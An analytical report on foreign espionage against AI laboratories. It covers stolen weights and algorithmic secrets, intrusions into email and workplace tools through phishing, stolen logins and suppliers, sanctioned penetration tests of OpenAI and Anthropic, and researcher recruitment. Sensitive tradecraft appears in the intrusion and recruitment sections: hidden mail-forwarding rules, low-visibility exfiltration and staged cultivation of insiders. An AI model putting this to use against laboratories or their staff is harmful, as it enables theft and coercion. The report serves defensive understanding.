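# Foreign Espionage Against AI Laboratories and the Recruitment of Researchers with Family Abroad

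## What foreign intelligence services want from an AI laboratory

Espionage against AI laboratories is the secret collection of their files, knowledge and plans by or for a foreign state. The main targets are frontier laboratories, which train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. To train a model, a laboratory runs a very large amount of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers until its output is good. The finished numbers are the model. A state that wants the same capability can buy chips and hire researchers, or try to take what a laboratory already has.

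A foreign intelligence service can obtain what it wants from an AI laboratory by breaking into computer systems or by finding an insider, meaning anyone with authorised access to the laboratory's premises, systems or plans, including contractors. Which method suits the service depends largely on what it is after.

### Services, contractors and rivals

News reports often use "foreign spies" for actors with different employers and aims. Intelligence services are arms of the state. In China, the Ministry of State Security, with its provincial departments and municipal bureaus, handles most civilian foreign intelligence, while the army has its own units for human sources and for hacking, according to *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report by the Washington think tank ITIF. Contractors are private firms and individuals who carry out tasks for a service. US prosecutors allege that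 Xu Zewei did such work at Shanghai Powerock Network, under the direction of the ministry's Shanghai bureau. Italy arrested him in July 2025 at the request of the United States.

A commercial rival collects information for itself, and a company that hires an engineer who brings stolen files may have had no contact with any intelligence service. ITIF argues that the line between commercial and state collection is thin in China, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist with intelligence work. The law requires them to help when asked, but it is not evidence that anyone asked in a particular case. Although China dominates the public record, the US government is also concerned about other countries. A strike force it set up in 2023 covers the theft and illegal export of technology to Russia and Iran as well as China.

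The actors also differ in resources. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five categories on this basis. Industrial espionage groups fall into the middle category, with roughly ten professionals working for several months on up to $1 million. A standard operation by a leading state service involves about 100 people, a year of work and $10 million, and RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 of these annually. Their few highest-priority operations might involve 1,000 people and $1 billion. A laboratory that can keep out a competitor may therefore still be vulnerable to a state service that commits enough resources.

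### Model weights

A trained model is a file of learned numbers, called weights. For the largest models, the file is terabytes in size and is normally stored on servers in data centres. Many employees use the model daily, but few need to read the whole file, so a laboratory can give only a small number of people the access needed to copy it.

According to RAND, a thief would still need two things. One is computing power to run the model, which in 2024 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). The other is the architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which the thief may be able to reconstruct from clues in the file itself. The thief avoids the cost of training, which RAND cited estimates of as $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*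 (Mahmood, 2026), an advocacy paper, cites up to $400 million for single large runs in 2024 and says that costs have risen since.

Stolen weights work at once, and the new owner can adapt them without the restrictions that the laboratory placed on its customers. But they are one model, fixed on the day of the theft. Studying them may reveal some of the methods behind them; they do not come with instructions for building a successor. (A rival can also imitate a model by distillation, training its own on the outputs of another, without ever touching the file.)

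### Algorithmic secrets

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models or train them more cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, sorts them by the stage at which they apply. Some, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data, concern the training run. Others improve a model after its main training, often cheaply, and a third group makes the finished model faster or more capable in use.

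An AI laboratory's technical secrets range from a prompting trick that takes a few sentences to explain to a complete training pipeline that can take tens of thousands of lines of code. Their size is a poor guide to their value. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is compact enough that participants in RAND's workshop could imagine a similar idea leaking through an overheard phone call. Participants also discussed the value of knowing what does not work, which spares a rival months of failed experiments and which a laboratory may never have written down.

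Many people at an AI laboratory may know a given technical secret, including the researchers who had the idea, the engineers who have to apply it and the executives who saw it in a presentation. It is also recorded in code, design documents and chat messages. Outsiders can infer some secrets from a model's behaviour or speed.

A thief needs more resources to use a stolen training recipe than to use stolen model weights. The recipe is of little direct use to a state without a large stock of chips, suitable data and engineers able to follow it, though such a state could sell it. A recipe can be worth more than any single model to a recipient that has all of these, because it improves every model trained afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further. A rival that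 had learned the technique before its publication could have made each of its own models markedly more useful.

Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year. By this rough estimate, a full year's lead in methods would be worth as much as having nearly three times as many chips. The estimate is an average over many improvements, a large share of them published, so it is a poor guide to the value of any one secret. Some secrets lose their value within weeks because another laboratory finds the same thing.

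### Code and infrastructure designs

Laboratories use source code and infrastructure designs to turn ideas into working systems. These include the training software, the programs that spread one job over thousands of chips, and the layout of the machines. They are kept in code repositories and technical documents, mostly held by engineers, though some suppliers can access parts of them. A thief still needs comparable hardware, or people who can rewrite the software for different hardware, but avoids much of the trial and error.

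Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, argued in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that a thief can quickly put AI code to new use, whereas someone who steals a chipmaker's secrets must still find the resources to build the hardware. He is right about the software, but the contrast is too simple for a frontier training system, which can't run without chips.

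Google announced in 2010 that intruders from China had stolen portions of its source code in a campaign that also hit several dozen other corporations. Infrastructure was a target in the best-known AI case, in which a federal jury convicted the Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026.

### Plans

A laboratory's plans include its release schedule, orders for computing power, talks with partners and dealings with governments. These plans are in email, calendars, slide decks and draft contracts, and the people who hold them are often executives, lawyers, policy staff or assistants rather than researchers. A thief needs no chips and little technical skill to use them. Speed matters more, because information such as a release date loses its value once the release has happened.

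Neither RAND study covers plans, and the precedents come from other industries. Starting in 2008, a hacking campaign that the security firm McAfee named Night Dragon sought oil companies' bids and information about possible drilling sites. Data went to China, but the state's role remained unclear. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with economic espionage and related offences. According to ITIF, the targets included communications between the solar manufacturer SolarWorld and its lawyers about a trade dispute, and internal discussions at the aluminium producer Alcoa about a partnership with a Chinese state-owned company.

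Intelligence services and commercial rivals differ most clearly in what they want to learn from a laboratory's plans. A competitor cares about prices and launch dates, while a government may care more about information with no market value, such as what the laboratory has told another government about a model's military or cyber uses. A list of who works on which project would also help a service choose its next target.

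### Two terabytes against one message

A model with one trillion parameters (learned numbers), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Copying it over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second would take 160,000 seconds, about 44 hours. Compressing it to one byte per parameter would halve the time. If the laboratory capped traffic out of its servers at 1 megabit a second, the uncompressed file would take about 185 days to copy. In each case the theft produces a long, unusual flow of data, and RAND gives the size of frontier models as a reason why unauthorised copying is easier to monitor or prevent.

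A training insight written out in 2,000 characters is a billionth of the size, at one byte per character. It crosses the same connection in under a millisecond and looks like any other message. A researcher who remembers it can also pass it on in person, without using the connection.

Stealing weights requires an intrusion, or an insider with the access to copy them from the servers, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. Code also has to be copied, but fifty thousand lines take up only about two megabytes and can be sent quickly. A person is often the better source for algorithmic secrets, because they can explain why a method works, say which attempts failed and answer further questions. An intruder who reads documents and chat can still collect a great deal. Stealing plans mostly requires an intrusion into email, where months of reading will usually reveal more than a single conversation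 with a recruit would, unless the recruit is senior.

Experts take the same view of algorithmic secrets. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consistently ranked human intelligence, the use of people as sources, as their top concern. Of the study's twenty participants, three specialised in such attacks and one in AI research. They were judging what is feasible, and nobody has a count of actual thefts to compare with their judgement.

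### Two offences in US law

American prosecutors can charge the theft of any of these assets under two sections of Title 18 in the United States Code's *Protection of Trade Secrets* (2011). Both sections cover stealing, copying, sending or knowingly receiving a trade secret, and attempting or conspiring to do so, but they differ in what prosecutors must prove about the defendant's purpose.

Section 1832, theft of trade secrets, requires that the defendant intended to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. The secret must also be linked to interstate or foreign commerce. The maximum prison term is ten years. Section 1831, economic espionage, replaces these requirements with proof that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent.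 The maximum is fifteen years.

A foreign instrumentality can be a company or an institution as well as a spy agency, provided that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it. A foreign agent is anyone who acts as an officer, employee or representative of such a government. The benefit need not be economic. *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refers to "any manner of benefit". It advises judges to use the instruction where there is evidence that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity. The jury must find that the defendant intended or knew that there would be such a benefit, so the prosecution need not show that the secret ever reached the state. For an attempt or a conspiracy, the prosecution also need not show that the information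 was a trade secret, so long as the defendant reasonably believed that it was.

A conviction for economic espionage establishes what the defendant meant or knew, but it doesn't require proof that an intelligence service recruited anyone. A charge of ordinary trade secret theft does not rule out a state's involvement, because the evidence of a foreign beneficiary may have been too weak to support an espionage charge. Prosecutors can also bring both charges on the same facts. In 2021 a jury convicted Xiaorong You, an engineer who had taken formulas for food-can coatings, of economic espionage and conspiracy to steal trade secrets.

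Under either section, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because it is not generally known. The definition can cover a business plan or an idea that exists only in someone's memory. But a laboratory that let its methods circulate freely might struggle to meet the first condition.

### The warnings of 2024

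In March 2024, the month of Ding's indictment, Axios quoted Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, who expected AI companies to face what chipmakers had faced over the previous five years. He said that even organisations that took the problem seriously were being hacked. John Carlin, formerly of the Justice Department, said that some of the smaller companies he had spoken to "just haven't thought about it at all". Axios said that Google and Microsoft were exceptions and had paid for counter-espionage programmes for years.

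The most widely read warning came on 4 June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he argued that laboratories must protect both model weights and algorithmic secrets, and that protecting the secrets was more urgent. He thought stealing GPT-4 would not help China much, but that laboratories were already inventing the methods behind far stronger systems. He claimed that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets with almost no background checks or separation between projects, that laboratories kept material on easily hacked online services, and that a spy could learn a lot by attending San Francisco parties or looking through office windows. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

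Aschenbrenner had seen one laboratory from within, and his essay argued for government involvement in security. For most of his claims, he gave no incident that a reader could check. The only theft of AI secrets he cited was Ding's at Google, whose AI laboratory he thought was perhaps the best protected of all. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night. His stronger evidence was Google DeepMind's own safety framework, which by his account placed the company at level 0 on a security scale that ran to 4. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, challenged the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's forecast of human-level AI by 2027. That challenge weakens the case for his timetable more than it weakens his description of the offices.

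His 24 months ended in June 2026. The kind of leak he feared most, through talk or a glimpse of a screen, could have happened without leaving any public trace. There is slightly more evidence about the state of defences. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers might already be applying the basic measures he had described as missing, though they relied on experts and published literature and did not audit any company.

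## Intrusions into email, chat and other workplace tools

An intruder who can't reach the servers that hold a model's weights may still be able to read what the staff write about it. Workplace tools are the email, chat, document, code and search systems that a laboratory's staff use. Researchers use them to argue about why a training run failed, engineers use them to share designs and sometimes passwords, and managers use them to decide who will work on what. Personnel software holds salaries and job offers. Much of a laboratory's algorithmic knowledge and nearly all of its plans pass through these systems, even if nobody meant to store them there.

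Email, chat and other workplace tools are harder to protect than model weights because many employees need access to them, whereas a laboratory can limit access to the weights to a few people. Most companies also rent these tools from outside suppliers, who run them on their own servers. Companies then connect the tools to one another, so a flaw in a sales program can give an intruder a way into the chat system. Infobae's commentary *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) describes each AI laboratory as two companies, one that builds the model under vault-like security and another that pays wages and sells licences using the same software as any manufacturer.

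An intruder with a stolen login can read whatever its owner can read, so how much each employee can see also matters. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. Some employees had warned leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information with relative ease. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Internal AI search tools make wide access more useful to an intruder. According to a court filing, an OpenAI engineer used one to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and an outsider with a stolen login could ask the same question.

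### From entry to discovery

An intrusion into workplace tools usually runs through entry, search, collection and discovery. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (2026), by Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, who work on threat intelligence at Google, is one of the most detailed public accounts. It traces a group that Google calls UNC6508 and links to China. The group's known victims are hospitals, universities, military health institutions and medical regulators in North America, not AI laboratories. The case is still relevant to AI laboratories because the group stole email through an administrator's account, and every laboratory has email and administrator accounts.

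Intruders commonly get in by phishing, using stolen logins, or going through a supplier. A phishing message tricks someone into opening a harmful file or typing a password into a fake page. Defenders have a fair chance of spotting it because a mail filter can flag the attachment and security software can detect a new program on a laptop.

Intruders who use a stolen login leave fewer signs. In its *Global Threat Report*, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malicious software, because intruders used valid logins and approved connections between online services. Defenders can still look for logins from unfamiliar devices or places, or for a few failed attempts on each of many accounts, which suggest that someone is trying common passwords. Intrusions through a supplier are the hardest for the laboratory to detect, because the requests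 come from an application it has approved and the supplier often holds the fullest records.

UNC6508 entered one medical research university in September 2023 through a server that ran REDCap, a program for research databases and surveys. Google could not establish how the group got in, but saw it probing several organisations for outdated versions of REDCap that were still running. Three months later, the group installed software that recorded users' logins and survived updates. More than a year after the first break-in, it used one of those logins to enter an administrator's account, because the same credentials worked on both systems. The university could have noticed the altered program files or the administrator's login. Checking the login's country would not have helped, because the group routed its connections through US addresses.

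Once inside, an intruder has to find the right people and projects. Access records can show an account running unusual searches or opening documents unrelated to its owner's job. It is easy to spot a sales account reading training code, but harder to spot an intruder using a researcher's account to read about other researchers' experiments, especially where staff are encouraged to follow one another's work.

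**Collection.** Slow, steady copying may be harder to notice than a large download at three in the morning. The group UNC6508 used a standard feature of office email that lets administrators set rules for messages containing certain words. Its rule sent a copy of every matching email to an outside Gmail account, with no sign visible to the sender or recipient. The terms covered military strategy, foreign policy, advanced technology and medical research, and Google lists artificial intelligence among the group's interests. An administrator who reviewed the list of rules would have found one with the misspelt name "Patroit", and the log of administrators' changes would have recorded its creation. Google now advises customers to check both.

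Text is also far smaller than a model. Suppose that a laboratory's 1,000 employees each write 40 chat messages a day, at 200 characters each, for 250 working days. That makes 10 million messages, or about 2 gigabytes before compression, a thousandth of the two-terabyte model in the earlier example. An intruder could copy the whole year of chat in under three minutes at 100 megabits a second. Under the strict cap of 1 megabit a second, copying the chat would take about four and a half hours, compared with half a year for the weights. A limit on outgoing traffic that protects the weights therefore gives the chat archive almost no protection, and none if the archive is on a supplier's servers.

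The group remained active at the university until November 2025, 26 months after it first gained entry. Google then closed the Gmail account and told the affected organisations. A victim still has to work out what it lost, and one that keeps access records for only six months could not reconstruct the first year and a half of the intrusion. Whitsell told CyberScoop that the known victims were probably only a fraction of a larger campaign.

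Google has high confidence that one group was responsible, because the intrusions shared infrastructure, used the same custom software and had similar targets. It ties the group to the Chinese state more loosely, based on interests that match those of earlier Chinese espionage, and does not name an agency. The report is good evidence that a capable group linked to China was looking for AI research in other people's email. It is unknown whether the group ever got into a company that trains frontier models.

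### What an archive reveals about people

UNC6508's mail rule also contained the work addresses and phone numbers of specific people in defence, technology and medicine, so the group had evidently decided whose correspondence it wanted. Google doesn't report that anyone later approached those people, and the list may have served only to filter mail.

An intelligence service that wants to recruit someone can use a message archive to learn things that would otherwise be slow and risky to find out. Messages show who has access to which system and who understands a given training method, often the person who answers everyone's questions rather than the one with the senior title. Complaints about a manager, a refused promotion or a cancelled project may point to someone who is ready to leave. Salary records and outside offers suggest how far money might sway someone, and calendars show who will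 be abroad and when. People also mention illness, debts and relatives to colleagues they trust.

The archive also lowers the service's risk. A loyal employee can report a clumsy approach to the security team and put the whole laboratory on guard, so it helps to rule people out in advance. After recruiting a source, the service can compare what the source says with the documents it already holds.

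An intelligence service can map much of a laboratory from public sources, because research papers list their authors and professional networking sites list employers. From stolen messages, it can also learn about unpublished projects and staff morale. No public case shows a service using stolen messages to choose an AI researcher to recruit, so the argument that message archives help recruiters rests on what they contain and what recruiters need to know.

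### Attacks on laboratory staff

The best-known intrusion into a laboratory's internal discussions became public more than a year after it happened. On 4 July 2024 the New York Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that a hacker had broken into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest work. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports*. Executives told the board, and told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*, they told neither the public nor the FBI, because the hacker had stolen no customer or partner data.

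OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, Verdict reported. This is the victim's own judgement at second hand, and because OpenAI did not report the breach to the FBI, outside investigators had no obvious occasion to test it. Still, nothing public contradicts it, so the breach should not be counted as foreign espionage. It does show that one person, apparently without a state's resources, could read discussions of unpublished methods. A laboratory that reasoned as OpenAI did in keeping the breach quiet would also stay silent about a theft of algorithmic secrets alone, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that few have occurred.

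A phishing campaign in May 2024 is more likely to have been the work of a state, although the evidence is thin. The email security company Proofpoint found that the emails went to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected directly to one leading American AI organisation. According to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*, the sender posed as a user having problems with an AI tool and attached a file that supposedly described them. The file would have installed SugarGh0st, a program that gives an outsider remote control of a computer and records what its user types.

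Proofpoint's *Security Brief* attributes the campaign only tentatively. SugarGh0st is a modified version of an old tool that Chinese-speaking hackers typically use, and Cisco Talos, Cisco's research group, had found signs in earlier campaigns that the operators worked in Chinese. Proofpoint confirmed those signs but had no further evidence to strengthen the attribution, and it could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. It thought the likely aim was to obtain non-public information about generative AI, because the message mentioned an AI tool, asked for contact with technical staff and went to so few people. A tool becomes weaker evidence of who is using it as its use spreads, and Cisco Talos later cited this case as a sign that SugarGh0st was spreading to new kinds of target.

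Proofpoint did not name the organisation or any victim whose computer the attackers had entered. In October 2024 OpenAI said that a group it called SweetSpecter, which it suspected was based in China, had sent emails of this kind to OpenAI employees, and that the company's filters had kept them out of corporate inboxes. On the public record, the attempt failed. It was narrowly targeted and well chosen, but it used simple tools and took far less effort than RAND's highest category of attacker could make.

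More recent evidence about the laboratories' defences comes from security researchers, who have a reason to publish what they find. In July 2026, three people from a small company, Hacktron AI, reached OpenAI's internal code repository in under 72 hours, starting with a malicious image on OpenAI's public developer forum. According to Infobae, they spent less than $3,000 on AI services, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) described the work as security testing.

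Infobae notes that the researchers never accessed a model. But many training methods are written down in code, and OpenAI's own employees had complained about how much its code revealed. How much of the repository Hacktron could read, and for how long, matters more than how close it got to the weights. Hacktron's bill leaves out its researchers' time and skill, but it suggests that AI tools have made at least some intrusions far cheaper than the $1 million that RAND allowed for an industrial espionage group.

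### Entry through a supplier

In a similar case in October 2026, researchers from Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to look for weaknesses in business software that Anthropic and many other companies rent for sales and administration. They were taking part in a programme under which Anthropic pays outsiders to find flaws. In less than 12 hours the agents found ways to reach Anthropic's meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, including messages about its most advanced models. The Washington Post first reported the findings, based on a draft of Cathedral's report.

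Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It told reporters that they had not reached its code, its model weights or customers' conversations with its models. According to Inc. Russia, the company also said that it had detected the activity through its own monitoring before Cathedral reported it, had cut off the access the same day, and had found no sign of anyone else using the flaws. It disconnected the affected services until the suppliers confirmed the fixes.

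Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the case is, and both have an interest in the answer. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security danger and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Cathedral sells security services to the US government, and investors value it at $1.4 billion. Its board includes Marc Andreessen, whose remark about nightly Chinese downloads Aschenbrenner had quoted two years earlier. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post. He called them significant and said Anthropic could have handled its outside software much better.

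Cathedral's researchers accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours, but they had first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to its suppliers, as Anthropic pointed out in UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours*. This suggests that the company's own systems held up better than the rented ones. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration concluded that if a company only months old could get in, Chinese intelligence services would have little trouble. That is a fair guess about capability, but the official offered no evidence that any had done so. Anthropic's quick detection is somewhat reassuring, though a service that had prepared for months might need only a few hours to copy what it wanted.

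A theft of email from Microsoft shows that states attack the suppliers of workplace tools. In July 2023 Microsoft disclosed that Storm-0558, a group it says is based in China, had read email at about 25 organisations. The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, so it needed no customer's password. Its victims included Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, whose department controls exports of advanced chips. The State Department noticed the intrusion in its detailed access logs and alerted Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, also linked the group to China and concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the theft. Neither Microsoft nor the board could establish how the group got the key.

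In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed a second theft, this time from its own mailboxes. It blamed Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group had guessed the password of an old test account and used it to reach the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. In March Microsoft added that the group had reached some source code and was using information from the stolen emails, including passwords and keys sent by customers, to try to enter other systems.

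Both attributions are firmer than any in the AI cases because governments as well as Microsoft support them. Microsoft did not name an AI laboratory among the victims of either theft, but the thefts are indirectly relevant because a laboratory that rents its email depends on the supplier's security. In 2023, perfect passwords and well-trained staff would not have made a customer any less exposed. The Russian case also shows a state service using old emails to find credentials for other systems.

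### CrowdStrike's 58% figure

In June 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) announced that groups linked to China were behind more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies between April 2025 and March 2026. In its headline, CrowdStrike said that China "steals AI capabilities it can't build". Discussions of Chinese espionage against AI often cite the 58% figure.

The figure is a share of the intrusions that CrowdStrike's analysts observed and attributed to a state. CrowdStrike sells security software and investigates break-ins, so it has detailed information about some companies and very little about others. According to TechInformed, its technology sector covers computer hardware, IT services and consulting, semiconductors and software, so a frontier laboratory would be one company among many.

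The full breakdown is 58.5% for China, 22% for North Korea, 14.6% for Iran and 4.9% for Russia. Neither the press release nor CrowdStrike's blog post gives the number of intrusions behind these percentages. The smallest total that fits all four percentages is 41, divided into 24, 9, 6 and 2. The true total may be much larger, but if it were 41, reclassifying one of China's cases would lower its share by more than two percentage points.

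CrowdStrike also excluded the busiest group, Famous Chollima, from the breakdown because its volume would have skewed the data. Famous Chollima is CrowdStrike's name for North Koreans who obtain remote IT jobs under false identities. Elsewhere, the report attributes 47% of all state-sponsored interactive intrusions against the sector to this group. Interactive intrusions are those in which a person operates the victim's systems directly.

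If the excluded group of North Korean workers is counted, China's estimated share of intrusions falls from 58% to about 31% (0.585 × 53), and North Korea's rises from 22% to about 59% (47 + 0.22 × 53). In this estimate, the group accounts for 47% of the total and the remaining groups share 53%. The calculation assumes that "targeted" and "interactive" intrusions are the same events, and CrowdStrike does use "interactive" for the 58% figure in the notes to its own podcast. Excluding the group is defensible if the question is who spies for secrets, because CrowdStrike thinks the workers mainly want money. But readers who see the 58% figure with no mention of the exclusion, as in eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026), will take it for a share of all state activity. Criminals account for 65% of hands-on operations against the sector, more than any state.

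The evidence of a link to AI is weaker than the headline suggests. In its blog post on the same report, CrowdStrike (2026) writes only that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target", which it infers from China's economic goals. The post gives three examples of Chinese activity. One group went after mail systems in East and Southeast Asia that might lead to government correspondence, another tried common passwords at more than 340 mainly American organisations in several sectors, and a third kept long-term access to North American technology companies. CrowdStrike identifies none of the victims as an AI laboratory. It adds that Chinese groups also break into technology companies to reach their customers, in which case the victim's own secrets may not be the aim. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusations and told Reuters that China opposes hacking.

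The group that CrowdStrike left out may be closer to the laboratories' daily experience. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the papers for its share offering, wrote that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more such applications. The passage does not give the applicants' country. China's share across the technology sector could be 58% whether a given laboratory faced one serious attempt that year or a hundred, so estimating the risk to laboratories would require the number of intrusions at laboratories.

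## Recruitment by money, job offers and loyalty

An intelligence service needs a person inside the laboratory to explain a training method or report on a meeting that left no documents. A recruited insider is someone in the laboratory who knowingly passes information to a foreign state. Some recruits act under threat, including threats to relatives, while others act for money, a better job or the chance to serve a country.

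Employees also steal for themselves or for a foreign company, with no intelligence service involved. Government involvement has not been proven in the two best-known prosecutions of AI company staff, those of Linwei Ding at Google and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI.

### From spotting to handling

Intelligence officers commonly divide a recruitment into five stages: spotting, assessing, befriending, asking and handling. Spotting means finding people who have, or will soon have, access to something the service wants. The service then assesses whether each person can reach the material and what might persuade them to hand it over.

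Befriending can take months or years. An officer, or someone acting for one, offers favours that seem harmless, such as a paid lecture or a fee for a report based on published work. These build trust and get the person used to taking money for information. The officer asks for something secret only when a refusal seems unlikely. Once the person agrees, the officer begins handling them, which involves setting tasks, arranging payment and a safe way to communicate, and checking that the material is genuine.

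An officer can pose as a consultant, an academic or an investor throughout, so the source never learns who the information is for. Someone deceived this way is not strictly a recruited insider, but the laboratory loses the same information.

The case of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, shows most of these stages. In 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation, the American maker of aircraft engines, accepted an invitation to speak at a university in Nanjing for a fee and expenses. Xu met him there under a false name, posing as an official of a provincial science association, and later asked him for technical details of the company's designs. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgium arrested Xu in 2018 when he travelled there for a meeting, and an American jury convicted him in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage. Prosecutors had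 an identified officer and his messages, neither of which appears in the public record of the AI cases.

### Pay, posts, patriotism and romance

Cash is the simplest inducement, but it may be a weak one at a frontier laboratory, where an established researcher can hold shares worth far more than an intelligence service would normally pay for a report. A foreign state or company can compete more easily by offering a senior title, a laboratory to run or a stake in a new company. Governments also make such offers openly. China's talent plans, for example, fund specialists who bring their skills to the country. Many countries try to attract their scientists home, and applying to a talent plan is not evidence of theft.

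Patriotism often accompanies a job offer, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which persuaded someone. A researcher may sincerely want his country to have a strong AI industry. He may also use patriotic language because the officials who award the money expect it.

A romantic partner can persuade someone to pass on information, and an intelligence officer can pose as one. In November 2026 Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia after reports of a romantic relationship with a woman whom US intelligence officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) states that NPR has not independently verified the claims and that it is not known whether she influenced his lobbying for looser limits on chip sales to China.

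### False recruiters

In June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that Chinese military intelligence was using front companies to approach people online. The companies pose as consultancies or think tanks, have convincing websites and claim to be based outside China. *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*, an article by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes how the false recruiter requests an interview and then asks the candidate to write reports. The conversation moves to a platform that the recruiter describes as more secure. Payments of hundreds or thousands of dollars may come through a third-party service or in cryptocurrency.

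This procedure fits the first four stages of recruitment into what looks like a hiring process. The recruiter uses the advertisement to find people with the right background and the interview to learn what they know. The first report the client requests can be harmless. After the candidate has taken the client's money, the client can request another that requires information he knows only through work.

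ICIJ reporters received two such approaches after publishing an investigation into Chinese repression abroad. A firm that said it was in Singapore offered $300 an article, plus bonuses based on its clients' feedback. When the sender moved to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a different name. A second firm, supposedly in New York, asked for comments on a document and sent a link to it. The link resembled others that Chinese state-backed hackers had used to steal information, so a false recruiter may be trying to break into a computer as well as find a source.

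The agencies named government and military staff, journalists and academics as the targets, and ICIJ does not mention AI companies. But the method would also suit AI researchers, who receive genuine offers from recruiters and investors and would not find it odd to be asked for a paid opinion on where the field is heading. ICIJ does not say how many people agreed to write reports or later disclosed secrets.

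### Applicants under false identities

An intelligence service can also have one of its own people apply for a job at a lab, so it doesn't have to persuade an employee to change sides. The applicant still has to pass technical interviews and background checks, and new employees rarely start with access to the most valuable material.

The false applicants whom Anthropic described in the documents for its share offering may not have been trying to spy. Some may only have wanted wages, like the North Korean remote workers whom CrowdStrike tracks, and others may have been hiding a poor record. Constantin reports that Anthropic also warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. This warning is weaker evidence than Anthropic's statement that false applicants had already targeted it, because it describes only something that could happen, and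 companies that sell shares have a legal reason to list such possibilities generously.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding moved from China to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, worked for several technology companies and joined Google in 2019, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He became a permanent resident in 2021. At Google he helped develop software for the data centres where the company trains its models.

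Prosecutors say that on 21 May 2022 the Google engineer began copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, then turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, by the spring of 2023. Other reports mention more than 500 files, the number in the first indictment, or the more than 2,000 pages that contained trade secrets. The 1,255 documents average about 25 a week over the 49 weeks to 2 May 2023. An engineer might well open that many for his work, so the volume alone need not have looked suspicious.

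He took infrastructure designs, not a trained model. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the jury found that the material described Google's own AI chips and its systems built on graphics processors, the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, and a custom network card.

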